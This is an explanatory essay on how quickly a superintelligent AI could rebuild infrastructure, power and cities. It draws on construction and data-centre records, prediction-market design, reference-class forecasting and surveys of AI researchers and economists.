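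Robots would matter most in site work. The Empire State Building's crews raised its upper part at about a floor a day while mostly working normal days, five days a week. Robots working around the clock could put in about four times as many hours as a crew on a 40-hour week. But they would also need four times as many deliveries, and at the busiest time in the Empire State Building's construction, a truck already arrived almost every minute of the working day.

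Better technology has so far done surprisingly little to speed up site work, which gives some reason to doubt that it will get faster. Potter (2025), in *Labor Productivity in Construction*, reports that by some estimates output per worker in American construction rose only 1.1-fold between 1947 and 2010. *Building skyscrapers, and spending on major projects* finds that, with a few exceptions, each year's fastest skyscrapers have gone up no faster for almost a century. But nearly all of this work still relied on human hands, so we can't infer from it what robots would achieve.

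The main exception is prefabrication. In 2015 the Chinese company Broad Group assembled a 57-storey tower in 19 working days, after spending more than four months making the parts in a factory. Prefabrication saves less time on the first building than the 19-day figure suggests, but once a factory has a stock of parts, later buildings can go up in weeks.

Waiting for concrete to harden delays construction less than its standard strength test suggests. Engineers usually measure concrete's strength after 28 days, but builders support each new floor from below so they can continue sooner. Fast crews in New York pour a floor every two days, according to STRUCTURE magazine's *Coordinating Fast Paced Urban Construction*. Only the last floors add much waiting time, and steel frames or ready-made concrete parts can reduce it.

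The last steps are testing the building and moving in. Robots can check every pipe and cable at once, but someone still has to test the lifts and fire alarms under realistic conditions, and an inspector may insist on being there. People also have to want to use the building. The Empire State Building opened during the Depression and remained only partly occupied through the 1930s.

On these assumptions, robots working under ordinary rules don't shorten the 8.5 months spent on permits, finance, land, curing and moving in. By Amdahl's law, the project could then never go more than 2.8 times faster, even if everything else took no time. The special zone gives an eightfold speed-up mainly because of the government, since six of the nine months it saves compared with robots under ordinary rules come from permits, finance and land. Forecasters who expect very fast construction therefore need to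 explain why governments would allow it, as *AI 2027* does with its arms race.

### What could happen in a month or a year

Rebuilding the visible world in a month would be far faster than any construction in these records. It would require building about 440 times as fast as the world does now and producing cement about 170 times as fast. Even one block of flats takes three months in the most favourable case above. Molecular nanotechnology might make these comparisons irrelevant, but the forecast would then depend entirely on nanotechnology, and the historical records would not support it.

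A few showpiece districts could more plausibly be built within a year. A district with a million square metres of floor space would have about four times as much as the Empire State Building. At today's average floor space per person, that would be enough for the homes, shops and workplaces of about 30,000 people. The world adds that much floor space every two hours, and on the assumptions above the district would need less than half an hour of the world's cement production, so materials would not be an obstacle. The builders would only have to complete every step in time, and human workers came close to that with the Empire State Building without working around the clock.

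An ASI with a cooperative government, a cleared site and a ready design could therefore plausibly finish several such districts within a year of its arrival, even if people did most of the work. Three districts might astonish visitors, but they would make up only about a hundred-thousandth of the world's floor space.

A middle case is replacing a tenth of the world's floor space in one year, which would take nearly four times today's construction work. Construction could reach that rate by doubling each year for two years, or sooner if machines worked around the clock and builders had the materials. This would be a very large boom, but nine in ten buildings would still be old at the end of the year.

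### Electricity

Data centres are the best current test of how fast builders can work when money is no obstacle, because AI companies are in a race and will pay a great deal to finish a few months sooner. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* says that the largest go from empty land to operation in under two years. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* reports that sites Epoch tracks take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt, which is about the output of a large power station.

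The one-year figure was xAI's projection for Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* tracks the actual construction, mostly through satellite images. Machines began clearing land beside an existing building at the end of February 2025. Less than eight months later, the site had 239 megawatts of computers running. By mid-June 2026 it had 946 megawatts, or probably over a gigawatt including cooling. The fastest builder in the industry therefore took about 15 and a half months to reach that size, nearly 30% longer than it had projected.

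Announced start dates slip much further. SynMax, a data company, counted nearly 600 data-centre projects, totalling more than 30 gigawatts, that were at one time scheduled to start up in 2026. It now expects around 200 projects and 10 gigawatts that year. This is vendor data, but the gap is large enough to matter. Forecasters who add up announced projects could easily expect three times as much capacity in 2026 as companies will build.

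Supplying the electricity usually takes longer than building the data centre. Large American power plants have taken two to six years to build, according to Epoch AI's article on lead times. A new plant also needs permission to connect to the grid. Nearly 2,300 gigawatts of projects were waiting for a connection in the United States, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory figures cited in DevelopmentAid's *Taking stock of 2025’s energy transition*. The typical wait has grown from under two years in the early 2000s to over four years, and developers withdraw nearly 80% of their proposals.

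Equipment is also scarce. In 2025 American buyers typically waited two to three years for a large transformer, which changes the voltage of electricity so it can travel long distances. Makers of large gas turbines were booking deliveries for around the end of the decade.

Much of this waiting is time spent in a queue. Making a large transformer takes only months, so most of the delay comes from limited production, which more factories would increase. Grid operators spend part of the connection period studying how each new plant would affect the network. A superintelligence could probably do those studies in hours, and it could reject hopeless proposals early. It would still have to wait for landowners to accept the new lines and substations the plants need, and for crews to build them.

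A builder can also save time by avoiding the grid. xAI added a large battery facility and installed gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi. Epoch AI thinks it may have chosen that location to get faster approval. If a hundred companies tried this at once, they would soon run out of turbines. Solar panels with batteries are easier to scale up because factories already make them in enormous numbers. China added about 277 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2024. Because of night and clouds, panels produce only about 15% of their maximum output on average, so this is equivalent to about 40 gigawatts of continuous power.

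Countries also start with very different amounts of generating capacity. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that 30 gigawatts would be about 25% of Japan's capacity, half of France's and 90% of Britain's, and concludes that China and the United States can meet AI's power needs more easily. They could probably power robot factories more easily too. A superintelligence in Britain would have to nearly double the country's generating capacity to support an industrial expansion that one in China could power with a modest addition.

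### A sceptic's argument from infrastructure

The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder thinks such obstacles rule out fast change. In Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* (2024), she responds to Leopold Aschenbrenner, who predicted a 10-gigawatt computing cluster by 2028, a 100-gigawatt one by 2030, and robot factories that would soon cover the Nevada desert. She agrees that AI will soon outsmart people and then improve itself, but she doesn't believe the physical world could change as quickly. Robot factories need materials, which robots would have to mine and transport, and those robots would have to come from the factories. Making many more of one advanced product also requires making more of all its components. Plans need approval, and work that depends on people is slow. CERN, the European physics laboratory, spent years and $20 million just on a plan for its next collider. She expects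 the robot revolution to take decades at best.

Her point about components is right, and it is a good reply to anyone who thinks only about the final robot factory. But it doesn't imply a timeline of decades. In Binder's model, every industry has to supply all the others, and the economy still doubles in a year or two once machines do the work. The loop she describes, from mines to factories to robots and back to mines, is also how industry grows today. It limits how fast industry can grow, but she doesn't estimate that limit.

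The comparison with CERN has a different weakness. A new collider is a unique machine that many governments must agree to fund and none urgently needs. A 100-gigawatt programme could consist of a hundred sites like Colossus 2, built at the same time. If SynMax is right, builders may already be adding about 10 gigawatts in 2026, spread over about 200 projects. But Aschenbrenner expected that much in one cluster by 2028.

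Hossenfelder's objection about approvals is stronger, since projects would still need officials' permission however fast AIs could think or robots could work. Cost may be an even better objection. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 had cost $35.8 billion by June 2026, mostly for equipment that a data centre needs wherever it is built. At the same cost per gigawatt, a 100-gigawatt cluster would cost about $3.8 trillion, nearly four times what Aschenbrenner expected. Investors would have to be very sure of their returns to pay that before a superintelligence existed, and afterwards they would be competing with everyone else for the same transformers, turbines and chips.

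## How forecasters test a claim about the first year

Records of build times can count against a forecast only if the forecast is specific enough to be proved wrong. The claim "a year after superintelligence the world will be unrecognisable" is too vague, because a supporter could cite a new medicine as proof and a critic could cite an unchanged street as disproof. Forecasters avoid this by rewriting the claim as a question that specifies the event that starts the clock, a deadline, a threshold, and the source that will be used to settle the answer.

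The trigger is the hardest part to write. It could be that three judges, named in advance, agree that one AI system has beaten the best specialists in each of twenty listed fields. That would work better than "ASI exists", because a company might keep its system secret and experts might disagree about what it could do. The deadline could be 365 days after the judges' decision. The table gives three ways to finish the question.

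| Version | Threshold | Source | Wording to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity output doubles | Over some 30 days, the world generates twice as much as on the same dates a year earlier | Monthly figures from a named energy agency | "Twice as much in the year" |
| New city of a million | A million people live in permanent homes with water and power, where fewer than 10,000 lived before | Satellite images and a household survey | "A million residents" |
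| Self-replicating factory | A factory makes a working copy of itself from raw materials and a short list of permitted imports | Inspectors whom both sides accept | "Makes 99% of its own weight" |

Small differences in wording can change the answer. If electricity output starts rising on the day of the trigger and doubles smoothly over the year, the year's total is only 1.44 times the previous year's. For the total to double, output would have to reach 3.5 times its starting level by the end of the year.

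Forecasting questions need precise wording so that the wrong event doesn't satisfy them. A refugee camp could almost satisfy a loosely worded question about whether a large new city will appear within a year. About 700,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh in the year after August 2017, and most of them settled in one cluster of camps. Similarly, a factory could make 99% of its own parts by weight and still import every computer chip, because chips weigh so little.

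The three versions also test very different things. A factory could copy itself in a desert while life elsewhere went on as usual. Doubling the world's electricity would mean adding about 3,500 gigawatts of continuous power, nearly 90 times the average output of the solar panels China installed in 2024. The new city would need a million people who wanted to move there. Anyone who predicts an unrecognisable world should say in advance which of these would count as one.

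### A bet on explosive growth

In August 2026 the economist Benjamin Moll, the philosopher William MacAskill and three other people made a bet, recorded in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, US real GDP per person is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. Figures from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis determine the result.

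Most of the bet's terms close loopholes. Because the bettors measure growth from the previous peak, a rebound after a recession doesn't count. Only humans count as population, even if official statistics one day include AI systems. If growth comes out between 14.5% and 15.5%, the two sides wait for the bureau's third estimate, and later revisions don't change the result. A neutral arbiter, not yet chosen, would settle any dispute.

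MacAskill and two others have staked $60,000 against $240,000, so they break even on average if the chance of 15% annual growth is 20%. They may privately put the chance well above 20%, because they would probably be richer anyway in an economy growing that fast, so their winnings would matter less to them. The terms adjust payments only for consumer prices.

The bet applies whether or not powerful AI arrives. This makes it easy to settle, but it combines a forecast of whether powerful AI will arrive in time with a forecast of how fast the economy will grow once it does. For example, someone who expected ASI in 2034, and expected the economy to double every year after that, ought to bet against MacAskill.

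### Conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast keeps the two apart by asking what happens if ASI arrives. The probability is:

P(outcome if trigger) = P(trigger and outcome) / P(trigger)

In *Conditional Markets*, the George Mason University economist Robin Hanson shows how traders' prices could reveal a conditional probability, such as the chance of war if a government moves its troops. The same method works for ASI. Suppose one contract pays $1 if ASI arrives by 2035, and another pays $1 if it arrives by then and electricity output doubles within a year of its arrival. If they cost 40 cents and 2 cents, the conditional probability of doubling is 5%. But if the cheaper contract is mispriced by one cent, the true figure is 2.5% or 7.5%. Hanson lists markets with few traders among the likely problems, and few people would trade a contract like this one.

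A good conditional forecast can still mislead a government. *Conditional prediction markets are evidential, not causal* points out that such a forecast describes what happens if the trigger occurs, which may include things the trigger didn't cause. If ASI arrives by 2030, companies will probably have already built unusually many data centres, power plants and robots. Growth afterwards would be fast partly because of these, so a government that hurried to build ASI without them might get less growth.

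People can also dispute whether the event that starts the forecast period has happened. The market question *When AI has achieved AGI, will U.S. nominal GDP at least double* starts the period at a "widely recognized, public declaration" that an AI has achieved AGI or passed the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025 that a model had passed a version of that test, so traders could argue that the period has already started.

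That question has two further flaws. Its baseline is GDP in the first full calendar year after the declaration, so explosive growth in the first few months would raise the baseline and make a "yes" harder to reach. It also uses nominal GDP, which includes inflation. US nominal GDP more than doubled between 1970 and 1980, mostly because prices rose, and that growth would have been enough for a "yes".

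A conditional market usually cancels all trades and returns the money if its condition is never met. A trader who thinks the condition has a 10% chance of being met can expect only a tenth of the profit they would otherwise make from correcting a wrong price. Forecasters on Metaculus, a site that awards scores instead of money, have a similar problem. In *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow*, Barnett asked them whether world GDP would grow by at least 30% in any of the 15 years after human-level AI. In 2024 they put the chance at 57%, but nobody can score their answers until such AI exists, and perhaps not for 15 years after that.

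Some forecasts will be settled too late for anyone to be rewarded. Metaculus' *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed* (2021), a question about when world output first rises 25% above all previous years, takes forecasts until 2050 and is scheduled to resolve in 2200. Long waits also distort market prices. At 5% interest, a contract certain to pay $1 in 15 years is worth 48 cents today, so a low price may reflect the wait more than doubt about the outcome. Traders who bet correctly that AI will kill everyone could not collect their winnings. According to *Mantic Monday*, a column on prediction markets, many of the most important questions are distant, conditional or hard to resolve, and traders can bet on sports instead.

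Forecasters can partly get around this by asking about earlier steps. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) traces forecasts of AI's yearly contribution to growth, which range from 0.1% to 30%, to three assumptions whose consequences people can test now. For a claim about the first year after ASI, useful questions would include how soon robots can build a solar farm without help and how many such robots companies make each year.

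### Learning from past cases

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once joined a team that was writing a school curriculum in Israel. Its members estimated they would finish in 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had taken. He recalled that about 40% had given up and none of the others had finished in under seven years. The team carried on and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

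The expert's first forecast was an inside view, an estimate from the parts and mechanism of the project. His second was an outside view, which ignores those details and uses a reference class of past projects. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, turns the outside view into three steps. A planner finds a class of similar projects, works out how their results were distributed, and places the new project within that distribution.

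For example, past overruns on railway projects imply that a planner who wants a 50% chance of staying within budget should add 40% to the first estimate, and 68% for a 90% chance. These figures come from Flyvbjerg's data, as reported by Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025) in *Reference class forecasting*, a review of 61 articles on the method.

The review finds that the method usually improves forecasts, though in one comparison it beat other techniques only when the past projects closely resembled the new one. Narrowing the class makes the cases more alike but leaves fewer of them. Nobody has yet built a fusion power plant, so forecasters have to use other projects that were similarly new and complicated. This problem is more severe for forecasts about ASI. Flyvbjerg admits that the outside view can miss outcomes beyond all precedent, and that choosing a class is harder for unfamiliar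 technology.

### Choosing the class can decide the answer

Hanson has used past jumps in economic growth as his reference class. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* he estimates that farming made humanity's growth about 250 times faster than hunting and gathering had, and that industry then made it about 60 times faster again. He concludes that after another such jump the world economy, which he says doubles every 15 years, would double in "a week to a month". His own ratios give a slower result:

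15 years ÷ 250 ≈ 3 weeks

15 years ÷ 60 = 3 months

The table compares this class with three others.

| Reference class | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Cities (Shenzhen's population) | 4.5 years | 1.17 times |
| Wartime industry (US fighter planes) | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| Past jumps in growth, once complete | 3 weeks to 3 months | 16 to 100,000 times |
| Bacteria | 2 hours | Would outweigh the Earth in 11 days |

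Sceptics and enthusiasts can both take the outside view and still disagree, because they can choose different reference classes, such as cities or bacteria. Hanson's reference class, past jumps in economic growth, also supports a first-year transformation less than its doubling times suggest, because the jumps took time. He estimates that if the next jump were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, the economy would begin to double yearly within three years of a noticeable change.

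Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky have argued about this for more than twenty years. In 2005, Yudkowsky objected in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* that people tend to choose an analogy after deciding what the answer ought to be. Hanson replied in the same online discussion that imperfect comparisons can still be useful. He suggested putting Yudkowsky's own position in the class of predictions about events supposedly unlike anything before.

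Yudkowsky later called this kind of dispute "reference class tennis". In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* he compares using a good reference class to drawing balls from one barrel. A student who has finished many essays a day before the deadline will probably finish the next one then too, whatever the student plans. This prediction works because the new essay resembles the old ones as closely as they resemble each other. He doesn't think farming, industry and self-improving AI are that similar. Hanson replied beneath Yudkowsky's essay that he had offered many other arguments and had never tried to end the debate.

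Hanson's reference class is also weak because it contains so few cases. In *All of Brian Holtz's Comments + Replies*, Brian Holtz objects that two transitions in human history are too few to establish a law. Ege Erdil replies that forecasters can't assume today's growth rate will last forever either, so they need some model of how often such changes happen.

Daniel Kokotajlo would drop the phrase "outside view". In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"*, he guesses that only about 20% of its uses involve a real reference class. The rest include loose analogies, trust in experts and a feeling that something sounds too strange, which all get undeserved credit because reference classes have a good record. By his standard, all four rows of the table are analogies when applied to ASI. A forecaster can use them to decide what to investigate, but still has to explain why ASI would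 resemble one more than another.

### Whether cities are a fair yardstick

The strongest argument against judging ASI by the history of cities is that human limits slowed their construction. Shenzhen grew only as fast as people moved there, and the Empire State Building's crews mostly worked normal days. Nobody in these records was trying to build as fast as physics allows, and every project relied on people to design it, argue about it and learn from mistakes. City builders also couldn't make more builders the way robots could make more robots. The records agree with one another partly because the same human limits applied to every project. Records of land travel before the railways would have agreed for a similar reason, but a forecaster could have learned very little about trains from them.

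The best case for keeping the yardstick is that an ASI would start with today's factories, cranes, ships and power stations. Economists quoted in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* similarly doubt explosive growth because power plants, data centres and robot factories take many years to build. The records also include projects with few of the usual reasons for delay, such as Colossus 2, which took more than 15 months despite enormous funding and an urgent deadline. A forecaster can subtract every delay that an ASI might remove and see how much time is left. For the block of flats in the previous section, three months remained even with robots and a helpful government.

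The average city's pace is a poor guide to how fast an ASI would work. The fastest projects, with their avoidable delays removed, give a useful minimum for how long work would take in the ASI's first months. Anyone who forecasts something faster should name the step that the ASI would skip and say what would replace it. The minimum becomes less useful each year, because machines built in the first year could make later ones by methods that nobody uses today.

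### Breaking a claim into steps

Forecasters have no reliable reference class to draw on, so they also need the inside view. They list the steps that must all happen for the claim to be true and estimate the chance of each, assuming the earlier steps have happened. Multiplying these conditional probabilities gives the chance that all the steps happen.

A forecaster might think the self-replicating factory is equally likely to be easy for an ASI, with a 90% chance of success at each step, or hard, with a 30% chance at each step. Each step considered alone then has a 60% chance of success. These numbers only illustrate the method and are too generous for a real forecast.

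| Step within the first year | Chance considered alone | Chance if all earlier steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| The owner gets land, money and permits | 60% | 60% |
| The ASI produces a workable design | 60% | 75% |
| Suppliers deliver the first machines | 60% | 84% |
| Robots run the factory without people | 60% | 88% |
| The factory finishes a working copy | 60% | 89% |
| **All five** | **8%** | **30%** |

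The 8% comes from the common mistake of treating dependent steps as independent. Each success is evidence that the project is easy, so it raises the chance that the next step succeeds. The election forecaster Nate Silver made a similar mistake in August 2015. He listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%, but Trump won the nomination. Dependence can also lower the combined probability. If robot factories and data centres need the same transformers, building one makes it harder to build the other.

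Another common error is to forget alternative routes. The five steps describe a new factory, but the owner might convert an existing industrial complex. Suppose conversion has a 20% chance of succeeding if the project is easy and a 1% chance if it is hard. The total probability then rises from 30% to 34%. It would rise to 37% if the two routes were independent, but whatever blocks one is likely to block the other.

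Binder's plan for fast-growing solar power has alternatives to a step that a forecaster might treat as necessary, finding more iodine and caesium for its cells. In *The AI industrial explosion, part 4*, Binder says that iodine could also come from seawater, at a higher cost, and that other designs could probably do without caesium.

More detail doesn't always improve a forecast. In an experiment that Yudkowsky describes, people who made detailed plans for their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people asked only for a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before on average. A forecaster who lists many steps can get too low a number by multiplying carelessly, or too high a number by leaving out whatever usually goes wrong. Cantarelli and colleagues cite simulations in which a forecast that combined a reference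 class with a model of the project had smaller errors than either alone.

### Starting from one technology

In July 2026, Denain and Ho proposed a more thorough inside view, which estimates the speed of change one technology at a time. Researchers might assume, for example, that one AI can replace any remote worker and runs on a single H100, a common AI chip. Ten million such chips would then do the work of ten million people, and the researchers could vary the AIs' speed or assume they have robots.

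This extends an older practice called exploratory engineering, in which people work out whether a future machine is possible before anyone can build it. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg did this for self-copying space probes. They took a design from the 1980s, added a procedure for taking planets apart, and argued that within decades humanity could launch a project to colonise every galaxy it can reach. Denain and Ho prefer such studies to GDP forecasts, which can't show when a particular technology would exist.

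They also say that exploratory engineering is easier than ordinary forecasting because it only has to show a plausible path, not predict a date, but a claim about the first year does need a date. Tsiolkovsky, one of their hand-picked successes, was right about liquid fuel and could still have been decades wrong about when a rocket would reach space.

Modelling a weaker AI first can put an upper limit on how long a superintelligence would need. Suppose researchers showed that AIs equal to the best human engineers could develop a self-replicating factory in six rounds of tests, each lasting six weeks. Testing would then take about eight months, and smarter AIs should need no longer. The method can't set a lower limit. If the weaker AIs needed thirty rounds, which would take more than three years, a superintelligence might still need only five. That result would still be useful, because the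 two sides could argue about how many rounds better thinking can save.

### One month, one year and ten years

The table applies these tools to the electricity question, with time counted from when ASI first exists. The chances are rough judgements, and a forecaster could reasonably double or halve the middle one.

| Electricity output doubles within | Rough chance | What would raise it most | What would lower it most |
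|---|---|---|---|
| One month | Under 0.1% | A working machine that copies itself outdoors and makes power equipment | Little, since it is already close to zero |
| One year | 1–2% | Robot-built solar farms that double in weeks before ASI arrives | Tests showing that such solar cells fail outdoors |
| Ten years | 70% | Robots that can build power stations and more robots | An American–Chinese agreement to limit the build-out |

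For a one-month deadline, every reference class except bacteria suggests the claim is false. In a month, the world's solar factories could make enough panels for only about half a percent of the extra power. But bacteria don't support the claim, because, as Binder notes, fast-growing organisms such as algae can't generate electricity or carry energy over long distances. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on how likely nanotechnology is to work within days, so news about permits or robot sales should barely change it.

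One year is still too short for ordinary industry. In the fastest case of Binder's planning model, utilities take 2.4 years to double, counted from when machines can already do every job. His lightweight solar power system could be fast enough, since its theoretical limit is one doubling every 16 days. Growing from one gigawatt to 3,500 gigawatts would take about 12 doublings, or a little over six months at that limit. Even at that rate, builders would need a working gigawatt by the middle of the year. If each doubling took a month, they would need the first gigawatt on the day ASI arrived.

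The other two versions of the one-year question are more likely to come true. A city of a million people needs about as much floor space as the world adds in three days, so the hard part is finishing every step in time and persuading people to move. A 3% chance seems reasonable for the city. The factory might have a 10% chance if its owner is allowed to import chips, because a single site needs only one government to agree. Evidence about special economic zones should therefore raise the estimate for the factory much more than the one for electricity.

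The strongest evidence for the ten-year estimate is that China roughly tripled its electricity output between 2000 and 2010. China and the United States now generate nearly half of the world's electricity, so if both tripled their output over ten years and other countries grew 2% a year, the world total would double. China did this without ASI or robots, so an ASI with robots should be able to match it. The remaining 30% covers political limits, war, and the possibility that more efficient machines make so much power unnecessary. Slow growth in Chinese and American heavy industry two years after ASI should lower the estimate a lot, but slow adoption in hospitals and schools should hardly affect it.

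Doubling in ten years requires growth of only 7% a year, so a "yes" to whether that will happen would fit both a decade of fast growth and doubling every year. A forecaster could distinguish the two by raising the threshold to a tenfold increase, which would require growth of 26% a year.

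## What forecasting panels and past predictions show

Several organisations have asked groups of people what would follow human-level AI. Most of the questions are about technology or GDP, so the answers are only indirect evidence about factories and cities. Forecasts whose dates have passed give some idea of how much to trust such answers.

### What AI researchers expect

The largest survey of AI researchers is AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. 2,778 people who had published at leading conferences took it in October 2023. For some questions, they had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist at some point. This is defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The definition is stricter than most definitions of AGI because it includes physical tasks.

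| Expected result | People who answered | Median chance within 2 years | Median chance within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global technology improves dramatically faster, for example ten times | 298 | 20% | 80% |
| Machines are vastly better than people at all professions | 282 | 10% | 60% |

The typical researcher therefore thinks a tenfold speed-up will probably take more than two years but less than thirty. That range is too wide to show whether the change would come within a decade or be spread over several. Another 299 researchers judged the argument that, if AI did nearly all research, technological progress could become over ten times faster in under five years. 29% thought the argument was probably right, 24% gave it about an even chance, and 47% thought it was unlikely to be right.

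The two-year medians were also 20% and 10% in both the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers moved their forecast for human-level AI from 2060 to 2047. Recent progress evidently changed their minds about when such AI would come but not about how fast the world would change afterwards.

Small changes in wording can shift a forecast by decades. When AI Impacts asked researchers when machines could do every task, the forecast was 2047, but when it asked when machines could take over every occupation, the forecast was 2116. Machines that could do every task could presumably do every job, so the 69-year gap is hard to explain except by the wording. Only 15% of the researchers contacted replied, and those who did may hold unusual views.

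### The same condition, different economies

From October 2025 to February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people to forecast US economic growth assuming "rapid" AI progress. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters (people with an exceptional record in forecasting contests) and 401 members of the public.

In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms people at most cognitive and physical tasks by the end of 2030. AI researchers finish years of work in months or even days, and robots can assist in any home or factory. An ability counts only if the AI is as cheap and reliable as people. AI at this level is closer to AGI than to ASI. On average, economists gave the scenario a 14% chance and superforecasters gave it 12.6%.

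The table gives median forecasts of yearly growth. The last column gives the range from the median low estimate (10th percentile) to the median high estimate (90th percentile).

| Group | 2045–49, no condition | 2025–29, if rapid | 2045–49, if rapid | Range for 2045–49, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
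| Public | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |

The economy would double in a little over 13 years at 5.3% annual growth, the AI experts' median, and would take nearly eight years even at 9.3%, the top of their range. Economists expect 55% of adults to be working or looking for work in 2050 in this scenario, compared with 62% now. They evidently think people will still do much of the work twenty years after machines could do most of it better.

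Metaculus forecasters gave a 57% chance to a year of 30% growth after human-level AI, while the typical economist in the institute's survey gave only a 10% chance to growth above 7%. A gap this large probably reflects real disagreement, although a single exceptional year would satisfy the Metaculus question, and people who take explosive growth seriously may be more likely to answer it.

The institute's survey can't settle that disagreement, partly because of the years it covers. The first period ends at about the time the rapid scenario arrives, and the second begins about 15 years later. An economy that boomed in the 2030s and then ran into physical limits could be growing at an ordinary rate by 2045. The institute also capped growth forecasts at 10% when it pooled them, so the pooled results don't distinguish a forecast of 10% growth from one of 100%.

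### Whether they disagree about AI or about its effects

The Forecasting Research Institute found that most of the experts' disagreement about the long run came from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy. The economist Cunningham had argued that people disagree about the economic future mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. The institute also found more disagreement within groups than between them.

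That finding depends on how precisely the scenario describes AI. A robot that can assist in any factory might need a human supervisor or might run the factory alone. If two people pictured different robots, part of their apparent disagreement about AI's effects came from different assumptions about what it could do.

Interviews with AI researchers gave results similar to the survey's. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The researchers broadly agreed that AI would progress from an assistant to an autonomous developer of AI, but they disagreed about what would happen next. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading AI companies. Company researchers may know more about the newest systems, but people who expect enormous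 effects are also more likely to take jobs at these companies.

Forecasters would have less room to imagine different AIs if they were told exactly how the AI scored on tests. METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot in which eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters estimated the chance of rapid acceleration, and of its effects on society, given several hypothetical test results.

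Readers can also misread a panel's number. The institute's second project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), questions the same experts repeatedly. After criticism, the institute reworded LEAP's figure of 23% for rapid progress by 2030, which looks like a probability, as the share of panellists whom the average expert expects to choose that scenario, according to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. An expert could answer 23% either because they were certain that 23% of the panel would choose it or because they saw a 23% chance that everyone would.

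### How well futurists have done

Graders disagree widely about how accurate past futurists were. The inventor Ray Kurzweil made well over a hundred predictions for 2009 in a book he published in 1999, and later judged 86% of them correct or essentially correct. Volunteers organised by Stuart Armstrong accepted only about 42% of them, and about a quarter of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019.

In 2022 the consultancy Arb Research graded predictions by three science fiction writers. Among the predictions clear enough to judge, Arthur C. Clarke and Isaac Asimov were right a little under half the time, and Robert Heinlein about a quarter of the time.

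These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the predictions were. Being right 45% of the time is impressive for bold claims but poor for safe ones. The writers also rarely gave probabilities, so nobody can check whether they were right more often when they felt more confident. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a further weakness in forecasts of AGI, which is that people have tended to place it 15 to 25 years away no matter when they were asked. The evidence for this comes from a small set of predictions.

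### Where forecasters were too slow and too fast

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of progress with forecasts by experts, superforecasters, the public and Todd himself. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most. Heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

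The table sets some of these forecasts beside older ones about physical technology. FrontierMath is a test made up of very hard mathematics problems.

| Subject | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Solar power | From 23 gigawatts in 2009 to 244 in 2030 (International Energy Agency) | Passed 244 gigawatts in 2016 |
| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd's own forecast, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
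| AI solves a major open mathematics problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Tesla robotaxis | Over a million in 2020 (Elon Musk, 2019) | First service opened in 2025 with 10 to 20 cars |
| First machine that assembles objects molecule by molecule | Between 2000 and 2025 (five researchers, 1995) | None so far |
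| NEOM, Saudi Arabia | 1.5 million residents by 2030 | At most 100,000 now expected |

AI forecasts have sometimes overestimated progress and sometimes underestimated it. Epoch AI's *How Well Did Forecasters Predict 2025 AI Progress?* found that the median forecaster was mostly right about tests of AI research ability. On one coding test, forecasters expected a score of 88% by the end of 2025, and the best model reached 81%. The same forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half.

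Forecasters have also struggled to keep up with AI progress when their information was recent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that began on 20 April. Participants predicted the length of the longest task, on METR's measure, that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. According to Todd, AI had already reached three hours in April.

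Most forecasters were right, however, that AI would have little effect on GDP or employment by now. So a forecaster can badly underestimate AI's ability and still be right about its economic effects, at least for a few years.

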